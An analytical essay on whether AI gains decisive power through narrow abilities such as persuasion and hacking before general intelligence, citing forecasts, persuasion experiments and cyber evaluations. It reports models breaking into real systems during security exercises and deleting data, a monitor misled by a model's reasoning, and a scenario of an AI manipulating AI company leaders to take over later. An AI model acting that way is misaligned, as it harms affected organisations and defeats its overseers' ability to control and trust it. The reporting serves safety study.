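# Will AI become strategically decisive in narrow domains before it reaches general human-level intelligence?

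## Why human-level AI and economic growth may be the wrong milestones

Forecasts about artificial intelligence usually focus on either human-level AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), or a sharp acceleration of economic growth. AGI would match humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Since 2020 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has argued that both milestones may arrive too late to serve as warnings. He thinks AI could determine who controls the future while it is still worse than people at many things, and before its effects appear in growth statistics, because a few abilities matter far more for power than the rest. The usual candidates are persuasion, hacking, military and biological capability, and AI research itself. Such an ability counts as narrow here even if it belongs to a general-purpose model, as long as the model's other skills lag behind.

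A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology or other resources large enough for its holder to take control of the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the term in his 2014 book on superintelligence, and named six "cognitive superpowers" that an AI might use to gain such a lead. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the chapter on them, explains their uses. Intelligence amplification would let an AI improve itself, and strategizing would let it achieve distant goals against opposition. Social manipulation would help it win human support or escape human control. Hacking would bring in hardware, money and infrastructure, technology research would produce weapons and surveillance, and economic productivity would fund everything else. By Bostrom's definition, an AI has one of these superpowers only if its ability in that area substantially exceeds that of the rest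 of civilisation combined, so two rivals can never have the same one at once.

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, therefore distinguished superpowers from what he called supercapabilities, which are abilities that are enormous by today's standards. A supercapability is a superpower only if no rival of its own time can match it. Software that could break into any present-day network would be a supercapability, but it would give its owner no decisive advantage if the defenders of its day had equally good software. Testing one AI system can't show whether it has a superpower, because that depends on what everyone else has. Greater intelligence also doesn't automatically bring greater power. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom *Superintelligence 8* quotes, pointed out that brains grew far more before humans appeared than in the last step to humans, yet the earlier growth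 brought no comparable gain in power.

### Defining AI by its effects

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving, wanted a term for AI that matters whether or not it resembles a human mind. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) proposed the term "transformative AI" for AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He listed three ways AI could qualify. It could do everything human scientists would do to develop a technology that drives such a transition. It could do the tasks that account for most full-time jobs, or for more than half of world wages, at roughly the cost of human labour. Or an AI-based technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons could itself be the main cause of the transition. Only the mass automation of jobs requires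 anything close to AGI, and Karnofsky allowed for systems that lack many human abilities and have their effect through a few domains. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, reported that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it.

Later definitions used economic output. Ajeya Cotra, also of Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times faster, at about 30% a year instead of 3%, if people used it wherever it was profitable. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, used growth to measure takeoff, the period in which AI goes from modest to overwhelming capability. He defined takeoff as slow if world output doubles over four years (about 19% a year) before it first doubles within a single year. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, objected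 to both.

### The point of no return

In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (October 2020), Kokotajlo wanted forecasters to date the point of no return instead, which he defined as the day when people trying to reduce the risk from AI lose most of their ability to do so. That day could come years before any AI takes over, and he gave three examples. A laboratory might have a superhuman AI that nobody knows how to make safe, with competitors about to build their own and no time left to convince them of the danger. Weak and narrow systems might earn so much money across the economy that political opposition blocks any slowdown while safety research falls behind. Or AI that is good at little besides persuasion might make public debate so tribal that no government or company takes the risk seriously. Only the first example involves AGI. Kokotajlo added that people working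 to reduce the risk might lose their influence over several years, and that the loss may already have begun.

The concept is harder to work with than growth, partly because whether it is too late to reduce a risk depends on who is trying and by what means. Kokotajlo accepts this and measures the loss of influence against what a given group has now. But statistical offices publish growth figures every quarter, while no comparable data show when it becomes too late, and a claim that some group has lost most of its influence is difficult to prove wrong.

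### The argument against GDP

Kokotajlo doubted that anything other than AI, such as fusion power or space mining, could speed up the world economy within about twenty years, so faster growth in that period would be an effect of AI capabilities. A point of no return brought about by AI would also be an effect of AI capabilities. But the capabilities that raise growth may differ from those that decide who is in control. The two sets may arrive at different times and take different lengths of time to have their effects, so growth could accelerate before or after the point of no return. Anyone who expects the two events to coincide has to show that the two sets of capabilities are closely related and that the delays are similar.

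Cost is one reason to think P might come before G. New abilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems. AI has to be cheaper than workers to automate a large share of the world's jobs, but a single very capable system might be enough to be the power behind a political faction. Even if it cost a million dollars a day, or $365 million a year, a government or large company could pay for it. In a related scenario, Kokotajlo imagined a first human-level system that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. It is poor at recognising and handling objects but better than people at science and at predicting human behaviour, and it persuades its government that inadequate safeguards are good enough. The system has little effect on the economy because almost nobody can afford to run it. Prices would eventually fall, so such scenarios work only if the political contest is decided before that happens.

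Economic growth may also face longer delays than wars or political takeovers. Faster growth requires companies to design new products and robots, test them, build factories and chip plants, and displace established firms that have already paid their fixed costs. Kokotajlo's list of obstacles also includes a suggestion from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that regulation might keep AI out of much of the economy until AI is powerful enough to get around the regulators. An AI with bad aims would not need to take over anything at first if those in power kept ignoring the people who warn about it, whom Kokotajlo described in 2020 as a tiny group of researchers and bloggers. Ignoring such warnings would be harder now that worry about AI has spread well beyond that group.

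Some of the routes on his list do not require a scheming AI. Managers of a company or government project who dismiss the risk might use their own AI tools to win the argument. Rival states might keep their best systems off the market, so that economic output does not rise. Destruction may also be easier than growth. Kokotajlo noted that dozens of actors could already cause an existential catastrophe, while none could accelerate the world economy. He did not regard any of this as conclusive, and allowed that the point of no return might come just as growth takes off, or years afterwards. His only firm claim was that growth is a noisy guide to its timing.

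He also argued that growth is a poor guide whether the strategically relevant skills arrive together or apart. If they arrive together, a rapid takeoff becomes more likely, and growth accelerates only after the outcome is settled. If they arrive apart, the skills that raise growth could come before or after the skills that decide who is in control. He gave little attention to a third possibility, that the skills arrive together but slowly. Output and strategic power would then rise at the same time, and growth would be a reasonable gauge of both. Christiano expects something close to this. After discussing the essay with him, Kokotajlo reported that Christiano still thought growth would accelerate first, partly because AI products will have much shorter development cycles than earlier products, so companies can put one generation of AI to wide use before a substantially better one exists.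 In the notation above, g would be small. Kokotajlo found the point helpful but kept his view.

### European conquest as a precedent

Kokotajlo used European colonialism as historical evidence. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and their ships and forts dominated the world's oceans. The industrial revolution is usually dated from 1760, and growth picked up sharply only around 1850 on the chart he used, which came from David Roodman's model of world output. On this reading, anyone who wanted to prevent European domination had lost most of their chance about 150 years before growth accelerated.

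Christiano objected to the precedent, and Kokotajlo wrote that he takes the objection seriously. The chart presents a separate difficulty. Roodman's curve, whose median projection reaches infinity in 2047, is hyperbolic, meaning growth speeds up as the economy gets bigger. An economy that was "on trend" in 1700 was therefore already growing faster than in 1500 or 1000. Someone who tracked the growth rate closely might have noticed the world was changing, but could hardly have told who would end up in charge of it.

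The conquests also bear on how large an advantage a conqueror needs. In an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Kokotajlo described three of them. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and two years later had brought down an empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro entered the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, took the emperor hostage and gave orders through him. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand men, had by 1513 seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, sometimes from enemies who had more cannons than he did. Steel armour, horses and guns helped, but Kokotajlo doubted that 500 local warriors with the same equipment would have conquered Mexico. He guessed, noting that he was not a historian, that the invaders also had more practice in the strategy and diplomacy of conquest.

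Disease is the obvious rival explanation. Smallpox spread through Mexico during Cortés's campaign, and the Inca empire was in the middle of an epidemic and a civil war when Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo answers that disease did not help Afonso, and that even after losing 90% of their strength, the Aztecs and Incas would have been far stronger on paper than the men who beat them. This assumes that the damage was proportional to the deaths, which it probably was not. A society that loses most of its people also loses its rulers and its chain of command, so its capacity to fight can fall by much more than 90%. Afonso also captured ports but did not conquer the empires behind them.

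Local allies were at least as important. For the final assault on the Aztec capital in 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors. A coalition of local states defeated the Aztecs, and the Spaniards then betrayed their partners. Kokotajlo thought this supported his analogy, because people with AI advisers might defeat people without them and then find that the advisers are in charge. The cases suggest that a small force with a modest advantage can win when its opponents are divided, but they are not evidence that an advantage in a narrow domain is enough, because Cortés and Pizarro had the full range of human abilities.

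### Growth in 2026

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects the world economy to grow by 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027, after 3.5% growth in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026). At 3.1% a year, output takes about 23 years to double. Yet AI agents write and test software with little help, and AI systems solve research problems in mathematics. War in the Middle East has slowed growth, but the IMF estimated the net reduction from the closure of the Strait of Hormuz at only about 0.3 percentage points. ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) reports that the IMF judged the AI boom to be offsetting the damage from expensive oil and gas, with the United States and China accounting for more than three-quarters of net demand for imported chips and other AI equipment.

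These figures support Kokotajlo's claim that AI can become very capable well before growth accelerates, but not his further claim that a point of no return is likely to come in between. Growth of 3.1% is just as compatible with Christiano's forecast if AI able to decide who controls the future is still some way off.

### Can a weak system do something decisive?

Yudkowsky shares Kokotajlo's doubts about growth, but he has also made the most forceful case against expecting much from limited AI. He argues that a careful developer who builds a weak, safe system has achieved little, because somebody else will build a dangerous one months or years later. To save the world, the developer would need a "pivotal act", an action strong enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys it. Yudkowsky's stock example, which he does not recommend, is to destroy all the world's GPUs, the chips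 that train and run AI.

He maintains that no act is both weak enough to be safe and strong enough to be pivotal. If modest means were enough to stop rival projects, people could use them today without waiting for AI. They cannot, because their rivals are about as strong as they are and do not want to be stopped. Using a chatbot to improve public debate might be welcome, but it would not halt a competitor's project. He also argues that a developer cannot train only the one useful skill, because skills generalise, just as any method that learns to drive red cars also learns to drive blue ones.

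Much of this is compatible with Kokotajlo's position. Saving the world probably takes more power than leaving it unable to respond, because a rescuer has to stop every dangerous project everywhere and keep stopping them. A point of no return requires only that the people who might have intervened no longer can. Yudkowsky's account of when AI becomes dangerous also includes thresholds well short of superiority at everything. One is the ability to break into enough computers to build a smarter AI on them. Another is the ability to manipulate people as if they were machinery, given any channel for reaching them.

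The two claims do conflict over decisive strategic advantage. Anyone who takes control of the world has stopped every rival, so a narrow AI that made a takeover possible would also make a pivotal act possible. But Yudkowsky rules this out only for systems too weak to be dangerous, so a superb hacking system would not contradict him if it were dangerous.

The car example works best for closely related tasks. A model that can find software flaws to repair them can also find flaws to exploit them. The example is much weaker evidence that skill at programming brings skill at diplomacy, or that both reach a decisive level at the same time. If Yudkowsky is right that abilities develop together, Kokotajlo would have to give up his claim that narrow AI becomes decisive first. He could keep his claim about GDP, because his argument already allows for skills that arrive together.

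### Strategic skill as the threshold

*Not all capabilities will be created equal*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, places the threshold somewhere between a single narrow skill and full AGI. It proposes watching for "strategically superhuman" AI agents, meaning agents that are better than the best groups of humans at strategic action in the real world. Such an agent would have the skills of outstanding chief executives, military officers and statesmen. It can persuade, delegate, build coalitions, predict how people and groups will behave, and carry out plans over years while adjusting them to events. The essay argues that existential risk from AI agents begins no earlier than the arrival of agents with human-level strategic skill, and probably soon after. It also argues that humanity has lost on the day somebody creates a strategically superhuman agent without giving it compatible goals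 or enforcing limits on what it can do, even if nothing dramatic happens for a while.

An agent like this could lack many human skills. If it cannot solve a Rubik's Cube by hand, it can pay or persuade someone who can. A machine can also make up for a missing skill with another strength. The first chess programs to beat the world's best players very likely had a poorer feel for the game than their opponents, but won because they could search many more moves. Another strength may not always be enough, though. After Go programs had overtaken the best professionals, much weaker players learned to beat them by exploiting a specific blind spot. Opponents in politics or war would also look for blind spots, so an AI with uneven skills would be more vulnerable there than in work that nobody is trying to sabotage.

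Readers of *Not all capabilities will be created equal* questioned how stable its threshold is. Human groups also use AI, and if their strategic ability keeps rising with their tools, an AI could become very powerful without ever overtaking them. The author agreed that this was possible but was not very hopeful, since AI agents could adopt most of the same tools. Another reader objected that a clever agent on a laptop with hardly any money is no threat. The essay's definition already allows for this, because it refers to what an agent can do with the resources it has. That makes the threshold harder to test, since the same model might be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another where it has $10 billion to spend. The threshold also applies only to AI that acts as an agent. Several of Kokotajlo's scenarios involve no such agent, only people who use AI tools on one another and lose the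 ability to respond to the danger.

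## Persuasion as an early source of power

In a 2020 essay on "persuasion tools", Kokotajlo described how people might use AI to persuade one another. Most of the tools he listed already existed in a weak form. Analysers extend the focus groups, message tests and demographic research that campaigns and advertisers rely on. Feeders are the recommendation algorithms and search engines that determine much of what people read. A chatbot talks to its target directly, while a coach analyses a user's conversations with the target and suggests what to say next. He also imagined drugs that make people more suggestible, and inputs designed to make an AI switch sides. He expected such inputs to work on AIs but not on humans, because an attacker can steal a copy of an AI and run huge numbers of experiments on it.

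None of these tools has to match humans at everything. A language model that converses poorly could still predict a target's reactions well enough to coach someone else. Kokotajlo also thought it was possible to be much more persuasive than humans are. A complicated approach may work only in one exact version and on one kind of person, and no human has enough conversations to find that version. Software that talks to millions of people could find it, and would learn from each attempt much faster than earlier propagandists did.

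He expected political and religious movements to use the tools to recruit outsiders and keep their own members loyal. Large movements have more money and data, so they would get better tools, and the tools would improve with use. The result would probably be fewer and stronger ideologies, and public debate would become worse at recognising and solving problems. Risk from AI is one of those problems, so the point of no return could come earlier even if no AI sought power. Nobody would have to intend this, because people would use the tools to strengthen their existing beliefs, including false ones.

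Kokotajlo expected gradual progress, with defences improving too. He also expected a real but not massive decline in collective reasoning, though he had not ruled out something more extreme. He gave a 5% chance that the problem matters more than AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He later said that the part of the essay's title referring to an "AI takeover without AGI or agency" was a mistake. When a reader suggested that ideologies might become harder to leave without becoming fewer, he agreed that he had perhaps been wrong to emphasise their number. Another reader doubted that the problem had much to do with AI, since rivals in any conflict already promote whatever values people find most attractive. Kokotajlo replied that technology might now change faster than ideas can adapt to it.

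### What a 10% advantage is worth

One of his examples was a tool that gives a group's ideas a 10% higher replication rate, which he considered a big deal. Suppose two ideas start with the same number of followers, and the first idea's growth factor is 1.1 times the second's in each round of transmission. After 20 rounds, the first has 1.1^20, or about 6.7, times as many followers. This holds only if there are always new people to reach and the rival group never responds. If the rival group gets an equally good tool after ten rounds, the ratio stays at about 2.6.

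The starting point matters too when ideas compete for a fixed population. With the same advantage for 20 rounds, an idea that begins with half the population ends with 87% of it, but one that begins with 1% ends with only about 6%. An advantage that could make an established movement dominant would therefore leave a fringe movement small. The calculation also assumes that people who adopt an idea through AI pass it on as readily as anyone else. Experiments on AI persuasion usually measure how far one conversation changes one person's mind, not how readily that person then spreads the idea.

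Discussions of AI persuasion often conflate three effects. AI may shift average opinion across a population, persuade a powerful individual to take a step they would otherwise have refused, or make a society worse at telling good arguments from bad ones. Researchers have measured the first effect in detail but have hardly measured the other two.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 UK adults talked to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Offering facts and evidence was the most effective of eight strategies. It moved opinion by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3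 for a model told only to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points.

Personalisation helped much less than Kokotajlo's examples would suggest. Giving the model personal information about the user added 0.4 points on average, and no method of personalisation added more than 1 point. However, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites an earlier study in which messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive.

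The 2025 experiments also included a small version of the learning process Kokotajlo had in mind. The researchers used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a second model to predict which reply would change a user's opinion most. The chatbot then generated at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This added 2.3 points for openly available models but only about 0.6 points for leading commercial ones. Kokotajlo imagined millions of conversations, so the gain could grow with more data. But the method also made a model small enough for a laptop about as persuasive as a 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. If small groups can do that, large movements may not have much better tools than everyone else.

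More persuasive models were also less accurate. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate. The errors look more like a by-product of making so many claims than the cause of the persuasion, since telling a model to make things up did not make it significantly more convincing.

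### Contests with expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI with skilled human persuaders. The experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who were not told whether their partner was human. Three of the experiments concerned UK policies. The human persuaders included debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. These debaters helped choose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. The AI still moved opinion by about 13 points and was more persuasive than every human group.

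| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Forty-three of the debaters returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. Their results did not improve significantly, but the AI did no better than the coached debaters when the researchers held it to human length and speed. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI without these limits produced 294 words in under a second. With the limits, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. The AI's advantage therefore lies mostly in volume, and might shrink in a spoken conversation,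 where neither side can deliver 300 words at once.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised donations by 21 pence per person, and canvassers from a firm that had spent years fundraising for the charity raised them by 7 pence.

Most of these effects wore off. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later. Anyone who wanted lasting influence would probably have to keep talking to the same people.

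Beating human experts at persuasion also falls short of a superpower in Bostrom's sense, because opposing campaigns can use equally good models. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even with equal access, AI companies would have an advantage, since they can decide which positions their models will argue for.

### Altman's prediction

In an October 2023 post, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that AI would be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". He added that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes". The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces the post.

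For written conversations between strangers, he was right that persuasion would come first. When the contests with debaters began in October 2025, the best models were still worse than people at many other things. The words "well before" are harder to defend. By 2026 general models had overtaken human experts in several fields, including parts of mathematics, and the models that beat the debaters were also general. The same systems became good at persuasion and several other things at about the same time.

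A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an essay on LessWrong, guessed that the order would be the reverse of Altman's, reasoning that evolution had prepared the human mind for persuasion much more than for mathematics, which should make humans harder to beat at persuasion. Nobody has shown that AI is superhuman at persuasion in the full sense, which includes friendship, status and physical presence, so the guess may yet prove correct there.

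### Persuasion in ordinary use

Participants in these experiments were paid to discuss politics, whereas Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant, paid registered voters in three US states to get used to it for four weeks, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups had an unmodified assistant, and at the end one of them also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

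Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. Measured as support for a payment of $1,500 a month, the shifts were about 1 and 21 percentage points, and the 1-point estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero.

Lack of opportunity was part of the reason. The assistant brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the covert group never came across the subject, even though the researchers had added news stories and suggested topics to create more openings. But the message also had little effect on those who received it. Adjusting for exposure raises the estimate only to 0.068 standard deviations, and people whose conversations offered more openings were no more persuaded. A typical covert conversation had 54 words on the subject, compared with 212 in a typical open one. People in the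 covert group also rated the assistant as more biased than the control group did, and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

A determined company could have a larger effect. Velez and colleagues changed only the assistant's instructions, deliberately kept them restrained, and did not train the model to persuade. But more forceful arguments would also be easier to detect, and the researchers expect smaller effects on issues where people have already taken sides. A shift of 1 point could still decide a close election. That would put a faction in office for a term, far short of a decisive strategic advantage unless the faction uses that term to make itself impossible to remove.

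Altman has since described a slower kind of influence. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, recorded in October 2025, he worried that a model the whole world talks to might subtly convince people of something without anyone intending it. His host, the economist Tyler Cowen, answered that he finds people hard to persuade. The results of eight weeks of covert argument about one policy support Cowen's view, but Altman was thinking of influence on everyone at once, which would be difficult to measure because there would be no unaffected group for comparison.

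Covert campaigns already use AI. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI reported in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* that it had stopped two, one from Russia and one from Iran. The Russian operators ran a research centre in Latin America and used ChatGPT to help set it up and to create fake leaked documents. They mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that local employees apparently did not know whom they were working for, and that much of what the centre published was their own research. The Iranian network invented seven Western journalists and used nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026).

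OpenAI rated the campaigns 4 and 5 on a six-point severity scale. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, notes that the company had never before reported a campaign it considered high-impact. However, these ratings don't measure whether the campaigns changed people's minds. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, concludes that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that it remains uncertain whether they influence public opinion. In the Russian campaign, AI mostly saved work, and the operation still depended on people.

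### Persuading a few leaders

Small effects on the public would matter less if an AI needed to win over only a few people. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that because Lenin and Napoleon gained control of large states with human abilities, an AI only slightly better than humans at persuasion could choose suitable people and help them do the same. The AI could back many candidates at once and concentrate on those who make progress. In the essay, its first targets are the heads of AI companies, whose jobs select for optimism about AI and who tend to think well of what they have built. Controlling such a company would give access to the software its models write for others and to hundreds of millions of users.

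The essay grew out of a debate with a friend who believed that the market for power is roughly efficient. Unlike computers, which do not change their defences in the middle of an attack, people notice when someone is gaining influence and push back. The essay argues that this resistance has often failed in a crisis, and that AI may cause crises, for example through unemployment. History only partly supports this argument, because most people who set out to become dictators fail, and the successful ones are a poor guide to the odds of success.

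Backing many candidates improves the odds of success but increases the risk of exposure. If 20 attempts each had an independent 5% chance of success, there would be a 64% chance that at least one succeeded. But the attempts would not be independent, because one target who reported what was happening could put the others on guard.

There is little evidence that AI can control what a chosen individual does. In an online discussion of a scenario in which a superintelligence helps a chief executive rise to political power, one critic accepted that AI can nudge large categories of people. But the critic knew of no evidence that it can get particular individuals to do particular things, except perhaps through blackmail. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* relies on cases of "AI psychosis", in which people have damaged their lives under a chatbot's influence. Altman told Cowen that such cases are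 real but very rare. They also occurred among an enormous number of users, and nobody chose the victims in advance. Finding a few susceptible people among hundreds of millions is much easier than making one chosen person susceptible, especially if that person has advisers and lawyers.

The closest experimental evidence concerns small political acts. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments on real petitions with 14,779 people in the UK. In the second, a conversation with an AI made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, so results on opinion are a poor guide to what people will do. The effect on action was also concentrated among people who already supported the cause. An AI might therefore more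 easily hurry a leader who is already inclined to release a model or relax a safeguard than convert one who is opposed. No experiment has tested either kind of persuasion on a decision of that size.

Another commenter asked what an AI would do with such influence if it still needed humans to run the world. The reply was that it would convince everyone that alignment had been solved, speed up the production of robots and take over later. In this scenario, persuasion would give the AI time to develop other abilities but would not be enough by itself for a takeover. It could still be enough to create a point of no return if the AI convinced the people who could have stopped the project.

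### Effects on public reasoning

Kokotajlo's own argument depends less on leaders than on a general decline in reasoning, which is the hardest of these effects to measure. Experiments compare individuals after a few minutes or weeks, but this decline would develop over years and affect institutions too. It would also be hard to separate from the influence of social media, which he was already partly blaming for a decline before chatbots were any good.

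Some of the laboratory results do point in the direction he feared. In the contests with expert persuaders, people could hardly tell when they were being misled. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with people's feeling that their partner had lied or made things up, and false claims were as strongly associated as true ones with feeling that they had learned a lot. People who cannot filter out errors depend on whoever builds and instructs the model.

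The same ability can correct false beliefs. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations on average. This effect was larger than the one their own open conversation had on views of basic income. Whether AI makes public reasoning worse therefore depends partly on how often people encounter models instructed to mislead them, compared with models meant to be accurate, and on what they would otherwise have read or heard.

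## Hacking, nuclear deterrence and biological weapons

A better tool for hacking, nuclear strikes or biological attacks does not by itself let anyone control the future, because they also have to keep what they gain once everyone else responds. These attacks look like quicker routes to power than persuasion because they take effect whether or not their targets cooperate, whereas someone who persuades a government still needs that government to act.

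### From a software flaw to lasting control

Most software flaws are useless to an attacker. To exploit a flaw, an attacker has to turn it into a method that works reliably, find targets that run the vulnerable version, and get from the first machine to the ones that matter. The attacker then has to keep that access despite updates, password changes and people looking for intruders, and use it to gain something of lasting value, such as money, secrets or control over equipment.

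Defenders can interrupt a hacking attack at every step. They can fix the flaw before attackers use it, divide the network so that a breach of one machine exposes little else, watch for unusual activity, and rebuild from backups. As a last resort, owners can disconnect their machines. But attackers keep whatever they have copied, such as a weapon design or an AI model, even after defenders shut them out, so theft is probably the most lasting gain from hacking.

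AI has become very good at the early steps. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has them attack simulated company networks. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, was the first to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI then spent five months building a much harder one called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no entry point added on purpose. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

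Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing. At that price, $1 million would pay for almost 6,000 attempts. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier exercises.

The test conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The results therefore cover breaking into a network and moving around it, but not staying there while defenders try to remove the intruder. Real systems without planted flaws are also harder to attack. Irregular, a company that tests AI for security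 risks, used such systems in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, up from 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite".

### Break-ins during security tests

AI models have also broken into real systems by mistake. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases, all from security exercises built by the same outside partner. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

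In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for its fictional target of the same name, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An unreleased research model broke into outside accounts but stopped when it identified them as real. The fourth case, from January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

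Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. But they were still trying to solve their exercises, and Anthropic found no sign of other goals. None of them coordinated with other copies or tried to hide what it had done. The incidents therefore show that AI can get into real organisations without help, but they provide little evidence about whether it could keep that access against resistance.

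The delay in finding them is more worrying. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed the January break-in, which it did not discover until August. It later tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the incidents. Those that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour, but one that reviews a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's insistence that everything was simulated convinced the monitor too. An AI that wanted to keep its access would have more reason to give misleading explanations.

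### The race to patch PHP

In October 2026 attackers and defenders raced over two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) recounts that researchers had found several worrying bugs in 2024 but left them unfixed because nobody could exploit them. In 2026 the security firm Calif, with help from AI, turned bugs in PHP into working attacks. Calif warned the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language. The largest hosting companies received fixes before the public release on 21 October, and many operators took their sites offline as a precaution. The mass break-ins that Whittaker had expected did not follow.

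*PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that frontier AI had found the flaws before attackers did. But the defenders' lead was small. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first exploitation attempts to 17 October, four days before the patches were released, and reports mass activity soon after the release. On 26 October, the US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed that attackers were exploiting both flaws.

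*PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the security firm Dream found a suspected China-linked group had taken full control of 25 servers, apparently with AI assistance. Three of them were in a US government-affiliated environment. Although 25 is tiny compared with the millions of sites at risk, the number of machines is a poor measure of what an attacker has gained, because a state might learn more from three government servers than from a million shops and blogs. *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reports that a related flaw reopened the same line of attack in November.

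AI can help find software flaws and test fixes faster, but thousands of separate organisations still have to install those fixes. Many servers run outdated versions of PHP, and the PHP Foundation told Reuters that it was receiving more bug reports with about as many contributors as before. Defenders may therefore fall behind even if their AI is as good as the attackers'.

### Preparing the defences first

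Drexler argues that a stronger attacker would not necessarily win if the rest of the world has prepared. Very capable AI services could exist before any dangerous agent does, and people could use them to strengthen computer systems and physical defences while nobody opposes the work. An attacker who arrives later would have to overcome those defences. Drexler also expects any single AI system to be weaker than all the others combined, so people could use some AI systems to keep others in check.

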